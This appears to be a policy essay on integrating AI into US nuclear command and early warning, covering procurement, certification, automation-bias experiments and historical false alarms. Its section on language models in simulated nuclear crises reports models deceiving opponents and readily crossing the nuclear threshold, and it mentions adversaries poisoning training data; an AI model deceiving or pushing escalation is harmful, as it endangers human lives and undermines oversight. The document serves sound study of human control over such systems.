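The Pentagon's most ambitious public plan for combining evidence is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for prototypes with a deadline of 24 September 2026. It comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. The software would take in live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and show operators a continuously updated picture of missile and space threats. It would have to display new data within five seconds, preferably two, and handle bursts of around 200 times the normal data flow.

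The unit wants alerts that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". A human "on the loop" usually has only a veto, and an automated workflow needs no human. Whoever installed the software could choose any of the three, so buying it would not determine how much control people kept.

The request doesn't mention nuclear command. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, treats the project as missile defence, while Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, discusses it as a possible aid to nuclear early warning. Both readings are reasonable because the same satellites and radars serve both purposes. Peck also describes the planned system as open-source, but the unit asked for open standards, which let different companies' products work together without making their code public. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome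 Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

A combined picture built for missile defence could thus reach NORAD's crews even though no one had designed it for nuclear warning. A missile-defence commander might want alerts on weak evidence, because firing at a false target wastes only an interceptor. The same alerts would be too frequent and too alarming for an officer judging whether a nuclear attack had begun.

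The unit wants every output to show its reasoning and where its data came from. This would help officers check whether two sensors really agreed, if they had time.

A language model could also summarize intelligence reports and news for NORAD's staff. General Cotton said in 2024 that AI could analyse surveillance data and give commanders a unified picture much faster than older methods, but no public document describes warning crews using such a tool. Its effect could be large because it would shape officers' estimate of how likely an attack was before any alarm. With the illustrative sensor used earlier, raising that estimate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 raises the chance of attack after one alarm from about 50% to 91%. A summary that made an ordinary military exercise sound like preparation for war could cause that change even if the sensor readings stayed the same.

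### Targets, messages and repairs

STRATCOM's planners already use software to match weapons to targets. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to go further by reading new intelligence, moving targets up or down the list and proposing new strike options for officers to review. They base this partly on the phrase "adaptive nuclear planning" in the 2022 posture review. The phrase is weak evidence of AI, because STRATCOM already used the term "adaptive planning" in 1994.

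Conventional forces provide better evidence of what is possible. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built from AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Agahi writes that the US military used AI to identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran. She cites the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

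Faster targeting can also be dangerous when the software makes no errors. If it became good at finding mobile missile launchers, the country that owns them might fear losing them and be tempted to fire first.

AI could reroute communications when an enemy jams radio links or destroys relay stations. This would help least with the launch order, which is short and goes out by several routes at once. It would help more with conference calls and warning data, which need more capacity and so depend more on finding the best surviving link. Saltini and colleagues suggest that a Navy data link under development will probably use AI, though they acknowledge that its maker, BAE Systems, doesn't mention AI.

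For cyber defence, Hays points to work by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on programs that protect military networks automatically. Such a program could alert a human defender to unusual activity or disconnect the suspect computer. Automatic disconnection would be risky in a warning network, because a program that wrongly isolated a warning computer could cut off communications. In November 1961, dead communication lines were enough to make General Power send his bombers to the runway.

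Maintenance software would use readings from antennas and other equipment to predict which part will fail next. This could help at the ageing radar sites, where staff struggle to keep worn parts running.

### Has integration already begun?

Saltini and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in July 2025, concluded that the integration of advanced AI into nuclear command was "highly likely" to be under way. They noted that STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress was the first to have a section on AI and nuclear command, and that it called AI "central" to modernization. They also cited OpenAI's agreement to let researchers with security clearances at three nuclear weapons laboratories test its models, and Anthropic's work with the agency that oversees those laboratories to evaluate its own model's performance and risks in the nuclear domain.

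Six months later, Hays wrote that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the "critical decision nodes" of nuclear command. This is compatible with IST's statement about the whole system, because Hays was writing only about explicit policy decisions for its most important decision points.

IST's conclusion goes further than its evidence supports. The laboratories design and maintain warheads but don't judge warnings or send launch orders, so their work with AI companies reveals little about nuclear command. General Cotton's wording in 2025 suggests that adoption was at an early stage. He wrote of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", and he would have had less reason to describe a gap if his forces had already adopted AI.

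The false-track project supports IST's conclusion better than IST's own examples do. It was machine-learning software for the satellites that would probably give the first warning of a nuclear attack, and the Space Force paid for it. The project also makes the absence of an explicit decision about whether AI belongs in nuclear warning less reassuring. McCorvey said the competition let her avoid the "arduous" normal budget cycle, so software that shapes what warning crews see could arrive as a small maintenance upgrade without the President or Congress making that decision.

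STRATCOM's statements in 2026 do not make clear where AI would be added. Admiral Richard Correll, who took command in December 2025, told a House subcommittee in March that AI was among the technologies changing the character of war, according to The Washington Times (2026). Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that at the command's annual symposium that summer, he listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems and the modernization of nuclear command as separate items, so he may have been thinking of conventional forces when he mentioned AI. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports other remarks in which he stressed protecting the integrity of the information behind operational decisions and coordinating autonomous systems with human control.

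### Testing Hays's risk levels

Hays sorts possible uses of AI into three levels of risk, which he calls illustrative.

| Level | What could go wrong | Hays's examples, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| High | Catastrophic or irreversible consequences | Launching without human authorization; threat assessments by opaque models; crisis advice that people treat as authoritative; detecting faked signals with an automatic trigger for retaliation |
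| Medium | Worse decisions, more errors or instability | Message routing that bypasses key decision-makers; AI-assisted targeting; sorting the information that command centres see |
| Low | Limited direct consequences | Monitoring forces, sensors and communication links; scheduling maintenance; training simulators |

He is right to rank a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself as the highest risk. But his levels reflect only how bad the result could be, not how likely it is. The United States has promised not to build such a machine, whereas software that sorts information for commanders is an obvious next purchase. A President who orders a launch because of a misleading display would cause the same catastrophe, so this use, which he rates medium-risk, may account for more of the total danger.

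Several examples also combine a function with a design flaw, such as a model that nobody has verified, so the same function can fit more than one risk level. A false-track filter would be low-risk if it only labelled tracks and medium-risk if it decided which ones the crew saw first. It would belong in the top level if it silently discarded tracks from a real attack.

The low level is the least convincing. Hays puts routine monitoring there, but in June 1980 the false attack appeared in messages that NORAD sent only to check its communication lines. Sensor diagnostics matter too, because if the software reported a broken radar as healthy, officers would mistake the lack of detections for evidence against an attack.

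Even a training simulator could do harm. Crews have never seen a real nuclear attack, so the simulator teaches them what one looks like.

Maintenance scheduling mostly deserves its low ranking, as long as technicians review the schedule and the software does not take several radars out of service at once.

### No real attacks to learn from

Northrop Grumman could train its software on real tracks because satellites so often detect launches from missile tests, space missions and regional wars. But engineers have to simulate a nuclear attack, which might involve hundreds of long-range missiles at once, including types that had been fired only a few times, while explosions and jamming disturbed the sensors.

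A simulation contains only what its designers thought of. If they assume that an enemy will fire everything at once, software trained on their simulation may perform perfectly in every trial but misread a real attack that comes in waves. Testing it on more runs of the same simulation won't reveal the problem, because those runs make the same assumption. Test launches provide an independent check, but only of how the software handles one or a few missiles in good conditions.

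Even for ordinary launches, showing that errors are rare takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that software rejects fewer than one real missile in 10,000, engineers would need to test it on about 30,000 real missile tracks without it rejecting any. At the rate of 8,000 infrared events a year that CSIS reported for 2014, collecting those tracks would take almost four years, even if every event were a missile. To be equally confident that a system would falsely report a mass attack less than once a century, they would need about 300 years of operation without a false report.

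These calculations also assume that errors are independent. Software that fails to recognise a new type of missile will probably reject every missile of that type, so software with a very low average miss rate could still miss an entire attack.

### Approving software that keeps changing

Engineers traditionally test one version of a program, and officials approve that version for use until the next change. If the program follows fixed rules, testers can see which lines have changed and concentrate on what those lines affect, but retraining a learned model can alter its response to almost any input.

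Suppose an old model and its replacement each misclassify 100 of the 10,000 tracks in a test library. Both are 99% accurate, but the new model's mistakes could all be on tracks that the old one classified correctly. If those 100 were every track in the library from one kind of missile, the new model would have a serious new weakness that couldn't be seen by comparing the accuracy scores.

A frozen model would be easier to certify but would gradually go out of date. Stengel said that developers must add new foreign weapons to the training as they appear. The Defense Innovation Unit wants models of weapon performance that update in real time, and it favours companies that can automate retraining. If such a system changed itself during an attack, officers would be relying on an untested version.

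A safer method is to freeze each version, test it on a library of past tracks, and run it beside the old software for several months before crews depend on it. The unit requires companies to document their models, training data and test data, which would make this easier. But the side-by-side run would compare the two versions only on the events of those months, which almost certainly won't include a nuclear attack. Hays also describes a DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy, that aims to certify how AI systems behave in unfamiliar or hostile conditions.

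The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, proposes more broadly that every nuclear-armed country hold regular fail-safe reviews that cover AI. A fail-safe review is an independent examination of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Jeane Kirkpatrick's committee carried out one in 1992. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants new reviews because older ones could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately.

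Such a review could find problems that certifying individual programs would miss. For example, reviewers could follow a model's output from the office that bought the model to every command post that displays the output. Their findings would start to go out of date when the model was next retrained, so they would also need to set rules for later updates. The public might not learn much from the findings, since the government still keeps parts of the 1992 review secret.

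### Fewer false alarms, or different ones?

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning hope it will reduce false alarms and leave more time to decide. Agahi describes how software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier launches and check sensor data for odd patterns that suggest broken equipment. This might have helped in 1983, when Soviet software misidentified reflected sunlight as missiles, but only if the AI had been trained on a similar reflection.

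The filter for false tracks would help less than its 80% figure suggests. If there are 1,200 false alarms for each real event, removing 80% of them would still leave 240. A filter at the satellite ground station would also miss computer and message faults like those of 1979 and 1980.

Machine learning might have made the false alarm of November 1979 worse. Software trained on simulated attacks would probably have classified the simulated attack on NORAD's screens as real. A simple fixed rule comparing the screens with the direct sensor feeds could have exposed it.

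The software would also save little time, because officers would still have to wait for radar confirmation. Showing new data in two seconds instead of five saves only three seconds. Software could save minutes only if it made officers confident enough to act before the radar detected anything, which would mean giving up radar as an independent check.

Critics worry most about mistakes that crews have not learned to recognise. Experienced operators recognise sunlight on a cloud, but they wouldn't know in advance which harmless event a new model would classify as a missile with high confidence. Hays warns that adversaries could also deceive the system by corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading signals. An attacker would want real missiles to look like false alarms, while a third party hoping to start a war might want the system to report missiles that don't exist.

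The critics' most neglected concern is hidden dependence on conventional systems. Many parts of the nuclear command system also serve conventional forces, which Saltini and colleagues call "entanglement". If NORAD came to rely on a fusion program bought for missile defence, an enemy that attacked the program during a conventional war could also damage nuclear warning, perhaps without knowing it. American officers might then lose their view of the sky and reasonably suspect that a nuclear attack was coming.

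## Does a person still decide when machines supply the evidence?

If software has chosen the evidence, estimated the threat and listed the responses, a President with sole authority to launch may still have little to decide. Critics of "human in the loop" promises fear that the final human step would then be a formality. In experiments, people often resist a machine's advice, especially when they can check it, but a commander judging a nuclear warning can check far less than most participants could.

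### What commanders come to believe

Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the most serious risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes "what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving AI direct authority over nuclear weapons.

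He said that the most advanced models increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. They also create a risk he considers more insidious, "epistemic capture", which seems to mean that a commander's whole picture of a crisis comes from AI. An officer with automation bias might accept a high threat score without looking at the radar data. A captured officer might carefully study the intelligence summary, the assessment of the enemy's motives and the list of options without realising that the same software had produced all three.

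Much of this software would be outside the nuclear command system. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This supports Shanahan's argument, because officers' beliefs about an adversary come largely from ordinary intelligence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover such software.

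The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly asks what human control would mean if AI sped up a crisis so much that leaders had to rely on AI to keep up. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information. An overwhelmed leader would have good reason to ask for a summary, which might well come from another AI system.

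These are predictions about how people will behave, and researchers have begun to test parts of them.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

The largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these, an adviser gave an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and whether the advice was right.

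Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. This figure understates the adviser's influence, because random advice on a choice between two options agrees with the first answer about half the time. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer the adviser had supported, participants switched in nearly half of the cases where the adviser disagreed.

Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people rely on it more. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for participants with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. But half of the advice was correct, so switching wasn't always a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to welcome help.

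Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice, and the researchers' statistical model estimates that the rates in that half were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

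Kahn and colleagues name military education as a likely reason but say they can't prove it. The cadets took part three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and scored much higher in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%). The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and AI background, but it can't account for every other difference between the groups.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably inflated. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected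 good advice.

The cadets changed their answers about equally often for an AI (6.5%) and a human analyst (6.1%), so any weakness they had was for advice in general, not specifically for advice from machines.

Three features of these experiments probably make people look more independent than they would be in a warning centre:

- Participants gave their own answer before receiving any advice, whereas a missile-warning crew starts with the computer's report.
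- The adviser was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. A warning system that has been right for years could therefore be harder to doubt.
- The experiments measured only whether people accepted bad advice. They didn't test whether people fail to act because a machine stays silent, as could happen if a filter hid a real missile track.

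### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

Two other military experiments found no sign of automation bias. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026) and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm.

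This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. It's weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes, because a preference for human sources helps only if those sources are more accurate. Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers watched short films of a stranger approaching. The trainees aimed a remote gun with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those of AI recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

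With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, so some may have ignored them altogether. But the most likely explanation is that the trainees could see for themselves whether the stranger was carrying a rifle or a camera. NORAD's commander can't see an incoming missile. Everything the commander knows about it comes through sensors and software, so separate sensor feeds are the closest substitute for seeing it.

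### When crews trusted the machine, and when they didn't

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two coalition aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, did not work. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and lacked much of its communications equipment, so it had little chance to consult anyone else. It fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

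Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The organization's habit of relying on the automated settings made it worse. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. The crews were doing roughly what the Army had taught them, so warning individual operators about automation bias would not have fixed the problem.

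The Patriot crews had a confident classification, very little time and hardly any other evidence, conditions much like those that worry the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Having people in the loop did little to protect the aircraft.

Stanislav Petrov was right to distrust his computer in 1983, but people can also do harm by rejecting a machine's output. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own mistaken judgment instead.

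The public evidence doesn't appear to show that automation bias led to the strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, which Agahi treats as a case of unchecked AI assessments. At least 123 of the dead were children. The Washington Post and Bloomberg have reported that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and speed up targeting in the war against Iran. Their reporting establishes that AI had a role in the campaign, but not that software selected the school or that an officer approved the strike because of the software's recommendation. Minab would be evidence of automation bias only if an inquiry traced the choice of target to an AI output that a reviewer had accepted.

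The same caution applies to Gaza. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to review each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the crucial human judgment came when commanders set that level, before operators reviewed any targets.

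Speed can weaken review even when nobody trusts the software too much. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American Army corps, using an AI-based system called Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Even if those 20 people are excellent, far fewer people can notice that something looks wrong.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

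Whether an AI adviser is dangerous also depends on what it recommends. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three language models act as leaders in simulated nuclear crises that ran to more than 300 turns. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models have since overtaken all three. As *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) summarizes the results, the models deceived their opponents and reasoned about what those opponents were thinking, and all three readily crossed the nuclear threshold.

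Press coverage focused on one figure. AI Frontiers recounts that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time" and that the New York Post called them bloodthirsty. The figure is the share of simulated crises in which a nuclear weapon was used, not the share of individual moves. It also depends on how the scenarios are designed, since a desperate crisis with nuclear options will lead to more nuclear use than a trade dispute.

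In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines whether the language of the prompt also affects the answers, and its subtitle suggests asking in Japanese. If a model's restraint depends on the language of the question, officials shouldn't treat its advice as a settled judgment about the crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

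These simulations can show that a model doesn't reliably treat nuclear use as unthinkable, which is a good reason not to let it draft a President's options unsupervised. But the models in Payne's simulations played the leaders, with no official reading their recommendations and no lives at stake, so the results can't show what a President would do with a model's advice. A direct test would put officials through the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their choices.

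RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI is more useful for helping people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. A simulated opponent that behaves unexpectedly could expose a weak assumption in peacetime, when officials have weeks to argue about it. The same output would be much more dangerous during a crisis if officials took it as a prediction of the enemy's next move.

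### What makes a human review real?

Defenders of human control reply that better training, separate data, clear displays of uncertainty and enough time can keep human review from becoming a formality. The evidence for these remedies is uneven.

| Remedy | What the evidence shows | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as similar civilians | Training may not be the reason |
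| Independent data | Crews rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking direct sensor feeds | Few cases, and none during a severe crisis |
| More detail about the evidence | Israeli personnel became as willing to approve strikes based on AI information as on human information | More willingness to accept advice is not more accuracy |
| Showing how reliable the adviser is | Cadets changed 8.5% of answers for an adviser described as extensively tested, and 4.6% for one still in testing | The descriptions had no connection with whether the advice was right |
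| More time | In the nine-country experiment, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in harder rounds | The harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so time may not be the cause |

Giving reviewers independent data has the best support, because it has worked in real warning centres. Suppose software wrongly reports an attack in one of every 100 doubtful events, and a reviewer with separate data accepts 8% of those errors, roughly the cadets' rate. A false report would then go uncaught once in 1,250 doubtful events. If the reviewer saw only the software's summary and accepted 90% of its errors, that would happen about once in 111. The reviewer would have the same authority in both cases but would stop only 10% of the errors in the second.

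The cadets gave more weight to the adviser described as "extensively tested," although it was wrong just as often as the other one and they had no way to verify the description. Kahn and colleagues see this response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system, but the result is less encouraging than it looks. A confidence score on a warning display would have a similar effect, so it would help only if it were accurate for the event on the screen, which nobody can check for a mass nuclear attack.

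Longer explanations aren't a reliable fix either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or take a lot of effort to follow. The review found that the most effective designs make users question an output and verify it independently. This suggests an easy change for warning centres: officers could record their own judgment of the satellite and radar tracks before seeing any combined AI score. The aircraft experiments used that order but didn't compare it with showing the advice first, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

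Better records would show whether a remedy was working. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that units document both software flaws and user mistakes, and appoint an officer to report them to higher authority. It models this on the way the armed forces already report accidents. NORAD lacked such records before June 1980, which is one reason nobody can say exactly how common its machine faults were. For AI, the records should include cases in which an officer overruled the software and turned out to be wrong, because omitting them would make human judgment look better than it is.

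Training is a better remedy for crews than for the President. Crews can practise every month with deliberately faulty displays, and the Army could have trained Patriot operators to look for misclassified aircraft. A President has many other duties and might first see a realistic warning display in an emergency. The officers on the conference call would have to explain which evidence was independent and which had come from the same software, and even a well-trained staff would struggle to do that in a 30-second briefing.
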